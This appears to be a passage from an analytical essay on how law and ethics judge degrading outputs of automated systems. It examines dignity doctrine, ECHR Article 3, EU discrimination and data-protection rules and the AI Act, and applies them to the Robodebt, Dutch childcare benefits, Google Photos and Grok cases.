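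Susienka replies that a machine which treated everyone equally would still not recognise anyone as an equal. She would rather people worked on their own fairness than gave up on it. She concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, provided we admit what is lost. She also does not want to stop people from having an AI judge if they prefer one, for example because courts have a history of treating people like them unfairly. This second concession changes the argument, because if defendants can choose the machine without loss of dignity, then dignity gives them a claim to a human decision that they can waive.

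Le Moli (2022) goes further in *AI vs Human Dignity*, arguing that dignity can legally require a human decision even where AI would perform better. Her examples do not quite establish this. Two of them, cameras in changing rooms and a benefits system that shuts out people who cannot use computers, are objectionable because they intrude on people or exclude them. To support her claim, she would need an example of an automated decision that was accurate, fair and unintrusive but still degraded someone, and Susienka's sentencing example comes closest to that.

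A court could let the judge decide the sentence after seeing an AI system's recommendation. Susienka doubts that this would work, since people under pressure to conform will seldom overrule a system. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such people may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. If that happens, the defendant does not get the judge's attention, and the court does not admit that a machine decided the sentence.

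If a human judge and an AI system would produce equal results, a defendant has good reason to prefer the judge. That reason weakens as the judge's errors grow, because being judged by a person does little to make up for two extra years in prison. The concept of dignity doesn't tell us how much error a defendant should accept in order to have a human judge.

### Is dignity too vague?

A defendant who wants a human judge can appeal to dignity, and so can one who fears a human judge's prejudice and wants a machine instead. Critics of dignity see this flexibility as typical of the concept. *Große Würde kleine Münze* ("Great dignity, small change"), a 2001 essay in the German newspaper FAZ, complained that courts, scholars and the public were invoking dignity everywhere, and that even Dürig's object formula did little to restrain them.

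Zhao and Ren (2025), in *The Alignment of Values*, consider the objection that law needs more precise concepts than dignity. They answer that dignity helps people ask what it means to be human and where human authority should end. That may be true, but it is a reason to discuss dignity rather than to use it as a test. They also report proposals to extend the principle to future generations and the environment, the kind of broadening that worries the critics.

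Orwat replies more convincingly that courts have made the idea specific by applying it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *1 BvR 2378/98; 1 BvR 1084/99* (2004), on bugging private homes, held that the core of private life has absolute protection, which the state may not weigh against the need to fight crime. It added that listening in on a home does not always affect that core. Investigators can apply this rule even if its limits are uncertain. The aircraft judgment also drew a usable distinction between killing passengers and stopping attackers.

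One of the court's decisions concerned automated sorting. After the attacks of September 2001, German police searched databases for hidden terrorists, and a student filed a complaint. Kett-Straub reports in *Data Screening of Muslim Sleepers Unconstitutional* that in 2006 the court prohibited such preventive screening unless there was a concrete threat to important legal interests.

However, the judges based that decision on informational self-determination. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Selected decisions*, its guide to leading cases, lists both this ruling and the census judgment under data protection. Its human dignity section covers abortion, life imprisonment, a horror film, home surveillance and the aircraft case. So the reply succeeds only in part. Courts have turned dignity into firm rules for a few extreme situations, but have dealt with data mostly through a more specific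 right derived partly from dignity. Nor did the object formula alone decide the microcensus case, because the result also depended on distinctions between outward and intimate matters and between named and anonymous data. An applicant who wants a person to listen to her recording would need a similar rule for hiring, and none of these decisions provides one.

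## What the law forbids

Since the 1970s, European judges have been deciding what makes treatment degrading. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". A state may not suspend the ban in an emergency or weigh it against the need to fight terrorism, so it matters a great deal which acts the ban covers.

### Degrading treatment

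The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) summarises the case law, under which treatment is degrading when it humiliates or debases someone, showing a lack of respect for her human dignity, or when it arouses feelings of fear, anguish or inferiority that could break her resistance. In general, the treatment must also reach a *minimum level of severity*. To assess this, judges look at how long it lasted, its physical and mental effects, and sometimes the victim's age, sex and health. They also consider its purpose and context, and whether the victim was in a vulnerable position.

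The definition is based on the dignity standard, but the severity requirement makes the degree of harm matter too. Judges count an intent to humiliate against the state, but a state can breach Article 3 without one.

*Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978) concerned a 15-year-old boy whom a court on the Isle of Man had sentenced to three strokes of the birch. The police carried out the sentence in private, and he had no lasting injuries. The European Court of Human Rights still found the punishment degrading, because it may be enough that a victim is humiliated in his own eyes. The court also objected that the authorities had treated the boy as an object in their power, which recalls the German object formula. It held that the punishment would be degrading even if it deterred crime.

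The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015) concerned police officers who had slapped two young men in the face. A first panel of judges found no violation, but the Grand Chamber overruled it by 14 votes to 3. *The minimum level of severity test in light of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2024), a note by the court's Registry, explains that after the ruling, when people are under the control of state agents, judges now ask whether the person's own conduct made the treatment strictly necessary, rather than how severe it was. Treatment that fails this test is degrading.

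The dissenting judges, whose opinion the legal database Lexploria reproduces, thought the slaps unacceptable but too minor for Article 3, because an exasperated officer had struck each man once, without thinking, and neither suffered serious or long-term effects. Strasbourg Observers (2015), a blog about the court, replied that the dissenters had missed the point, because degradation is a wrong however much or little harm it causes. The majority's rule supports this view only for people facing the police. The severity test still applies elsewhere, so the court seems to be responding to the officers' power as much as to the insult. Hellman also treats power as a condition of demeaning treatment.

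### Why Article 3 rarely reaches software

The bookkeeper's comment would almost certainly fall below the severity threshold, because one unkind line in a hiring file is much milder than treatment that the judges have found did not breach Article 3. The guide lists a strip search with humiliating remarks as degrading treatment. But when prison officers were merely discourteous to visitors during a strip search, the judges found a breach only of Article 8, which protects private life. They reached the same result when Britain investigated and discharged members of its armed forces for their sexual orientation.

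Her prospective employer is also a private company, and the Convention binds states. A state may still be responsible for private abuse if it lacks adequate laws against such abuse, or if its authorities knew or should have known that a particular person faced a real and immediate risk and did too little to prevent it. Georgia was responsible on this basis when a mob abused and attacked gay rights activists after the police had promised to protect them.

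Automated outputs may also fail to qualify as "treatment", which according to the guide must result from an intentional act, not chance or negligence. This requirement is separate from an intention to humiliate. A vendor that never tested its transcription module on accented speech was negligent at most. The comment is harder to classify, because the company deliberately passes on whatever the system writes but did not choose these words.

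Article 3 might apply if the police used such a system. Suppose software in a custody suite generates a jeering remark about a suspect's voice, and an officer reads it to him. The Bouyid judgment covers any conduct by law-enforcement officers that diminishes human dignity, so the suspect would have an arguable case, although most of the decisions applying it concern physical force. The treatment would be the officer's act of reading the remark to him. If the remark stayed in the file and no officer read it to him, it would be much harder to say who had subjected him to any treatment.

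### Discrimination and the hidden comparison

Discrimination law binds private employers. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination through an apparently neutral practice, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Other directives cover sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

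The company would have to justify its transcription module. Finding good bookkeepers is a legitimate aim, but a module that garbles their answers is a poor way to find them, and it is hardly necessary if a better one is on sale. The justification test therefore resembles Thomsen's proposal to compare a system with the available alternatives. Unlike parity measures, the test lets a company defend an unequal result.

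The bookkeeper must first connect her accent to a protected ground. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded extra identification from a borrower because he was born outside Europe's free-trade area. The Court of Justice of the European Union found no ethnic discrimination, since country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin and the rule did not single out any ethnic group. The company could make the same argument about 200 non-native speakers from many countries. The bookkeeper would have a stronger case if she showed that the module fails people of her own ethnic origin in particular.

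She would also need evidence. Under EU law, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But those facts usually involve a comparison, and she knows only that one company rejected her.

A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software engineer born in Russia, without an interview. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked whether the company had hired someone else and on what criteria. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The refusal may not be enough on its own, but it helps an applicant who has other evidence, such as qualifications that plainly match the advertisement.

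The degrading comment would be the bookkeeper's best evidence. EU data protection law lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If her copy includes the comment, she has a document that links her accent to the low rating. If the system returned only the rating of 38, she would have to find out how the other 999 applicants fared. A vendor that removed the comment field to avoid embarrassment would also remove the clearest sign of unequal treatment.

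### Harassment

Discrimination law also uses the word "degrading" in its definition of *harassment*. Under the Race Equality Directive, harassment is unwanted conduct related to racial or ethnic origin that has the purpose or effect of violating a person's dignity and creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment. An unintended effect is enough, so no one has to prove that the people behind the software were prejudiced. The claimant also doesn't have to show that someone else was treated better.

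One comment in a file is unlikely to create a hostile environment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 is more generous to claimants because it requires either a violation of dignity or such an environment, and it protects job applicants. A tribunal considers how the claimant perceived the conduct and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. If the bookkeeper reads the comment and can link it to her ethnic origin, she could have a claim even if the company had invited her to an interview. If she never learns of it, the comment has had no effect on her, and insulting her was not the company's purpose.

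Under EU law, a statement can be discriminatory even without an identifiable victim. The director of Feryn, a Belgian company that fitted garage doors, said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had complained, because such statements are likely to discourage people from applying. This reasoning depends on the statement being public, and an output that only the hiring manager sees would not discourage applicants.

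### When a human must be involved

The applicant who wants a person to consider her case has some support from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the organisation must still let people contest it and have a human intervene.

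An organisation could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve every result. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem by holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. European guidelines add that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document by the Dutch data protection authority, breaks this down into practical requirements:

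- The person who reviews the result, whom the authority calls an assessor, must be able to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm ignores. If an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, the assessor should be able to notice that he was at the dentist.
- The assessor needs the skill to make the decision and a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its result.
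- The work has to allow enough time, which depends on the decision.
- The assessor must have authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary. Formal permission means little to a manager who sees that an alert names the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it.

The document also warns that a bare number can outweigh a better judgement. In its example, an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities starts to doubt this because an algorithm gave the cover letter a 9. The interviewer's impression is harder to explain than the score. By July 2025 the authority had developed guidelines from this work, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

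In the constructed case, the hiring manager invites everyone who scores 60 or more. If the manager listens to no recordings, they add nothing to the decision, and Article 22 probably applies. If they listen to recordings with scores near 60, they are involved in those decisions but not in the one about the bookkeeper, who scored 38. Advice from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) on using algorithms to select people for inspection suggests an additional safeguard. The authority considers such selection lawful without special legislation if a human then assesses each case meaningfully, but the organisation must first have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination.

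### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules. The case began when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. They blocked accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud and permanently for persistently low customer ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

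*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority's central finding was a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's automated decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has made a final ruling.

Uber disputes part of the account. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company accepts that it suspended some accounts over suspected fraud but says the suspensions were usually brief. It denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the appeal judges accept that denial, they will have to decide how much a short loss of income matters. A week without earnings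 can be serious for someone who drives for a living, so the rule could still apply, but the fine might look excessive.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The sum may change, since the article also cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of announced GDPR fines by value. The finding still clearly shows how Article 22 works. The authority did not have to show that Uber had blocked anyone wrongly, because even an accurate decision can breach the rule if no human takes part. This fits Susienka's view of automated sentencing.

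The rule may change. According to PPC Land, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make decisions automatically. A company would not have to let a human decide merely because one was available. The change would weaken the legal claim to a human decision, but not the moral arguments for one.

### What the AI Act prohibits

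The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 5 bans a few practices outright, and most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Three of the bans are directly relevant to the treatment of people in the hiring case.

*Social scoring* means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act bans it when the score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. If the hiring system marked the bookkeeper down for once quarrelling with her neighbours online, that could fall under the ban. The ban would not cover rating her answers to bookkeeping questions, even if the rating were wrong.

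The ban on *exploiting vulnerabilities* covers systems that take advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that pushes people in debt into ruinous loans. It does not cover a system that merely describes poor applicants with contempt, because this doesn't distort the applicants' behaviour.

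Employers may not use AI to infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as a voice, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. A system that detected nervousness in a bookkeeper's voice would therefore be illegal. The ban less clearly covers a system that secretly rates her as timid and unlikely to ask for a raise, because timidity is a character trait, not an emotion, although this rating seems more demeaning.

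From 2 December 2026, the Act will also ban AI practices that produce intimate imagery of people. This ban is closer to the expressive standard than the others are, because the objection centers on what the output depicts. Such an image can degrade the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### High-risk systems and the impact assessment

The Act permits most other systems that judge people but classes many of them as *high-risk*, including those that evaluate job applicants. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have duties such as checking data for bias and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including hiring.

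Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to those people, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

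The bookkeeper's prospective employer would not have to do this, because Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital using the same interview system to hire a bookkeeper would have to assess it, although its applicants would face the same risks.

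Even a hospital could complete the assessment without considering degradation. Article 27 refers to risks of harm, so an official would naturally list wrongful rejections and perhaps discrimination, but might never think of insulting comments if they see harm as a lost opportunity. Representatives of affected groups might well raise the issue, but the Act only suggests that deployers consult them where appropriate and does not require it.

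### Britain and Illinois

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Equality Act covers discrimination and harassment by employers, and its Human Rights Act requires public authorities to respect the Convention. Its rules on automated decisions have diverged from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions, provided they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and arrange human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The British bookkeeper can therefore ask for human intervention after her rejection, but she has no general right to it beforehand.

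In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. By convention the government has two months to respond. A single regulator could make a practical difference to the bookkeeper, who would at present take a complaint about her data to the Information Commissioner and a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal. But it would not by itself widen the range of wrongs either body can recognise.

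In the United States, Illinois has a law that covers almost exactly her situation. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment and hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating on protected grounds. An employer therefore cannot defend a biased system by showing that nobody intended the bias. Employers also may not use postcodes as a substitute for protected grounds, and must give notice when they use AI for recruitment or hiring decisions.

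An older Illinois law requires employers to tell applicants before a video interview that AI may analyse the recording, explain how the AI works and obtain consent. If an employer relies solely on that analysis to choose whom to meet in person, it must report to the state the race and ethnicity of those it selects and those it does not. Meister could not get this kind of information, and the Illinois law does not require employers to report it to applicants either. The report covers only race and ethnicity, so it could miss a disadvantage based on accent, and an employer can avoid reporting by giving a human some part in the choice.

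### Degrading outputs that no rule reaches

Suppose the system mocks an applicant, a native speaker, for his squeaky voice. He cannot point to a protected characteristic, the remark is too mild for Article 3, and Article 22 doesn't apply if a manager genuinely makes the decision. He could ask the company to erase the sentence, since the GDPR requires organisations to process data fairly and keep only what is relevant. But the law would then be treating the insult as an unnecessary record, just as it would a harmless note about his tie. Even if the system mocked all 1,000 applicants, each would be in the same position.

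The law also gives little protection to people whom an output insults only as members of a group. When a search engine suggests that Jews are evil, the words identify no individual, so a Jewish reader cannot easily rely on data protection law, and no one has refused her a job or service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to human dignity across their services, but this duty does not ban any particular suggestion or apply to smaller services. Laws against incitement to hatred cover the worst cases, but not outputs that describe a group as inferior without inciting hatred.

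The hardest case is still the comment about the bookkeeper that the system deletes before anyone opens it. A regulator could fault the company for generating and storing the comment, but she would be unlikely to have a claim for degrading treatment or harassment. If the comment is wrong because of what it says about her, the law offers no remedy.

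## Four deployed systems judged by each standard

The four faults are separate in the invented hiring case, but deployed systems tend to combine them. The evidence about these systems also varies. A Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses about Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, while what is known about Google Photos' "gorillas" label comes from one user's posts, the company's replies and some journalism.

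### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared each fortnight's share with what the person had reported at the time. Anyone who could not explain a difference owed a debt, which the department collected from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The system used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, but its outputs determined what people owed.

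Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the 26 fortnights of the Australian tax year, her pay is A$500 a fortnight. She therefore seems to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and the department would demand part of her benefits back. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so she owed nothing.

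Officials had long compared tax records with reported incomes, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. The Royal Commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how this changed. Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, checking with the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years, with as little human involvement as possible. Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact, and the department applied averaging to those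 who did not.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It stopped relying on averaging alone after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method broke social security law, and it later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. In 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

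The victims first settled for about A$112 million in 2021. Documents the Commission later made public supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a settlement with up to A$475 million in further compensation. Some of it is for people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028.

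SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a public service taskforce concluded that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two. One had misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions they made to investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

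Staff saw problems before the public did. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, objected in early 2016. According to The Canberra Times, the head of the department told staff in January 2017 that nothing had changed in how it calculated debts, and Taylor replied that she was being misled. The member of parliament Wilkie (2023), in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, claims to have been among the first to raise the alarm, in 2016, after hearing from distressed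 constituents.

The department applied one formula to everyone, which worked for people with steady pay but failed those whose earnings varied. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* singles out students, because the academic year does not match the tax year. An audit that compared only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might have missed this problem. Equal treatment counts against Robodebt only if people with irregular earnings are a group whose error rate matters. They surely are here, since benefits exist to support people in weeks when they earn little.

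The harm is easier to establish because the scheme can be compared with a realistic alternative. Under the old procedure, an officer who contacted the woman in the example could have learned that she had been out of work. Some other recipients are harder to classify because, after a proper recalculation, they owed at least as much as the government had taken. Averaging did not cost them money overall, though the way the department pursued them may have hurt them in other ways. The settlement includes them, but they must show some loss to receive a payment.

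The verdict under the expressive standard is less certain. A demand for A$2,000 contains no insult, and a government that thought highly of benefit recipients could have ruined the same people with the same formula. But this government announced the scheme in a package that included a welfare fraud taskforce with seconded federal police. The minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the department added a 10% penalty as if recipients had broken the rules on reporting income. In that setting a debt letter reads as an accusation, and the Royal Commission found that the scheme made many people feel like criminals. Beach accuses the officials behind it of "contumelious", or insulting, "disregard of individual rights". This criticizes the officials more than the figures they sent out, and it fits Hellman's suggestion that people can demean others by giving their interests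 too little weight.

Orwat cites Robodebt as an example of humiliation or degradation in welfare decisions. The best argument that it violated dignity relies on Martini and Nink's test, because people had no proper way to defend themselves. Recipients could respond online, but this was little use to someone whose letter had gone to an old address or whose former employer had closed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency avoid language that reinforces stigma and shame, and treat people in debt "fairly and with dignity". The settlement also provides for uncapped aggravated damages, which courts award to compensate people for being wronged in an insulting way.

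### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax office reclaims whatever it later decides they were not entitled to. From 2013 it used a self-learning system to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using whether an applicant was Dutch as one of the indicators was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the office still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier. In 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million.

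A high score could ruin parents only indirectly, because officials and judges then interpreted the law so strictly that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost them a whole year's benefit. The student magazine Spiegeloog, summarising work by Amnesty International and Politico, reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families, often poor and from ethnic minorities, of fraud. People lost jobs and homes, some victims killed themselves, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. It is hard to tell how much of this the score caused, since officials also cut off parents after investigating whole childminding agencies by hand.

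A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. In 2022 it acknowledged institutional racism at the tax office. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 more than 40,000 people had been recognised as victims, and many were still waiting for a full assessment of their losses.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez began challenging the tax office in 2014 on behalf of parents who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the office in 2017 for how it had treated them, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws made the affair national news from 2018. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. The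 memo dealt with how the office had stopped the benefits, not with the risk score.

The score clearly fails the standard of equal treatment, because two parents with otherwise identical applications could get different results if only one was Dutch. A non-Dutch parent who fills in her form correctly shouldn't face extra suspicion because other foreigners got theirs wrong. This applies even if, as the tax office might argue, non-Dutch parents did make more mistakes on the forms, perhaps because of the language, and the indicator could therefore have improved the score's predictions.

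The same defence is relevant to the expressive standard, because predicting that somebody will make a mistake on a form does not insult her character. The defence would be persuasive if officials had responded to high scores by helping parents with the paperwork, but they treated mistakes as signs of fraud. In practice, the score therefore linked foreign nationality with dishonesty, an old slur that meets the condition Maeda calls convention. Parents never saw the score, so the insult was mostly hidden, but the officials who acted on the score had power over them.

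The case against the system on grounds of dignity is also strong. Amnesty found that the official who examined a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. The official therefore could not consider whether the reasons for the score applied to that parent, and the parent could not answer them.

### Google Photos and the "gorillas" label

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by their contents, had labelled photographs of him and a friend "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within hours, and the company apologised and removed the label. Google did not publish a count of other people affected, and no court or regulator made a finding.

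*Wired* tested the app in 2018 and found that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, even in collections full of photos of them. *The New York Times* found in 2023 that the app still would not search for gorillas. Two former employees told the newspaper that Google had trained the system on too few pictures of Black people. Alciné was the first person known to have noticed the fault, and there is no public evidence that staff had raised it before the release.

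Too few training pictures would probably produce more errors for Black people than for white people, which would fail the test of equal error rates, but Google released no rates. Zunger mentioned that the app had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs. If it had mislabelled white people as dogs as often as it mislabelled Black people as gorillas, the error rates would have been equal. The two errors would still differ, because racists have for centuries compared Black people to apes to justify enslaving and ruling them, and labelling white people as dogs has no comparable history.

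Alciné lost no job, benefit or money because of the label. A defender of the harm-based standard could point to his distress, or to the effect on other Black users who read about it, but the harm from a single bad label seems too small to explain how objectionable it was. The expressive standard explains this better because it takes that history into account.

Google had little of the kind of power over Alciné that Hellman requires for an act to be demeaning, so the label might be merely an insult on her account. Reinhardt drops that requirement and can call the label demeaning. Google chose the vocabulary of labels and presented them to users as descriptions of their own photographs, so the label was not a coincidence like the fallen leaves.

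The dignity standard adds less here than in the welfare cases, because Google was not deciding anything about Alciné or using him for a purpose he could not accept, and he could reject the label as soon as he saw it. It is still natural to call the label a violation of dignity, since taken literally it means that the people in the photographs are not human.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, many users on the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images the group examined contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. These percentages do not show how many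 people Grok depicted or whether any of them had agreed.

The company should have expected the wave, because the technology news site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that users were asking Grok to remove women's clothes in photographs. Regulators have not established whether staff objected internally.

Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. X had already warned that it would act against anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By 15 January, X claimed to have stopped Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The block applied only in places where such editing is illegal, according to *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.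 CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok was still making sexualised images, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

In February 2026, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement about AI systems that make realistic images of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2026) does not name Grok, but the British office had already opened investigations into X and xAI over the chatbot.

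In October 2026 Ofcom announced that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X may respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok app because of gaps in the law. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has restricted that app after discussions with Ofcom.

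Under the equal treatment standard, the judgment of Grok depends on whether one compares requests or the people depicted. If Grok edited pictures of men as readily as pictures of women, it would treat similar requests alike, but most of the people it undressed would still be women, because users mostly asked for women. Comparing the people depicted seems fairer, since they requested nothing. But unequal numbers can't be the main complaint, because Grok could equalize them by undressing more men, which would harm more people.

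No regulator has yet measured the harm, but a public image can reach a woman's employer, her family or people who already harass her. Fear of more such images may also drive her off the platform. The harm-based standard is harder to apply to an image that one user makes, keeps to himself and deletes.

Users asked for the images, so it is less clear who expressed contempt. X's warning placed the responsibility on users, and a man who has Grok post an undressed image of a stranger plainly treats her as available for his amusement. But X's own chatbot made and posted the image, so the company did more than supply a tool. Its conduct became harder to defend once it knew how people were using Grok, and harder still if it left the function on wherever the law allowed.

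Context matters for these images, as it did for the prison shorts. Crowell & Moring report that Musk posted a picture of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, in a bikini. The picture was crude, but people have always mocked prime ministers, and it did little to lower his standing. If a stranger posted the same kind of picture of a schoolteacher under her own photograph, it would expose her to people she has far less protection against. Ofcom calls the deepfakes of real people "demeaning", although it is investigating illegal content rather than degradation as such.

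This is the clearest violation of the dignity standard. The woman never had the chance to agree, so the user and the company fail Korsgaard's test of consent. The standard also applies to the image that nobody else sees, because its maker has still used her merely as a means. If she had asked Grok for the same picture of herself, there might be nothing to object to.

### Where the verdicts differ

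| Case | Equal treatment | Harm | Expression | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fails people with irregular earnings | Severe | Disputable: no insult in the figures, but accusation in their presentation | Violated by the procedure |
| Dutch benefits | Clear failure | Severe, though the score's share is uncertain | Demeaning: foreign nationality as a sign of fraud | Violated by unexplained group suspicion |
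| Google Photos | Probable failure, with no published rates | Slight | Clearly demeaning | Partly violated: denies humanity, decides nothing |
| Grok | Depends on the comparison | Probably serious for many, not yet measured | Clearly demeaning | Clearly violated |

The verdicts on harm and expression are closest to opposite for Robodebt and Google Photos. Robodebt failed mainly on harm, because it took people's money and kinder letters would not have returned it. Google Photos failed mainly on expression, since compensating Alciné would not have made the label acceptable while it remained in the app.

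The remedies differ for the same reason. Refunds and compensation repair much of Robodebt's financial harm. In the Dutch case, removing nationality from the score would have ended that form of unequal treatment, but the strict repayment rule would still have ruined whichever families officials examined next. By contrast, Google's deletion of the label stopped the insult with little inconvenience to users, since few need to search for gorillas, but it did not make the system better at recognising Black people.

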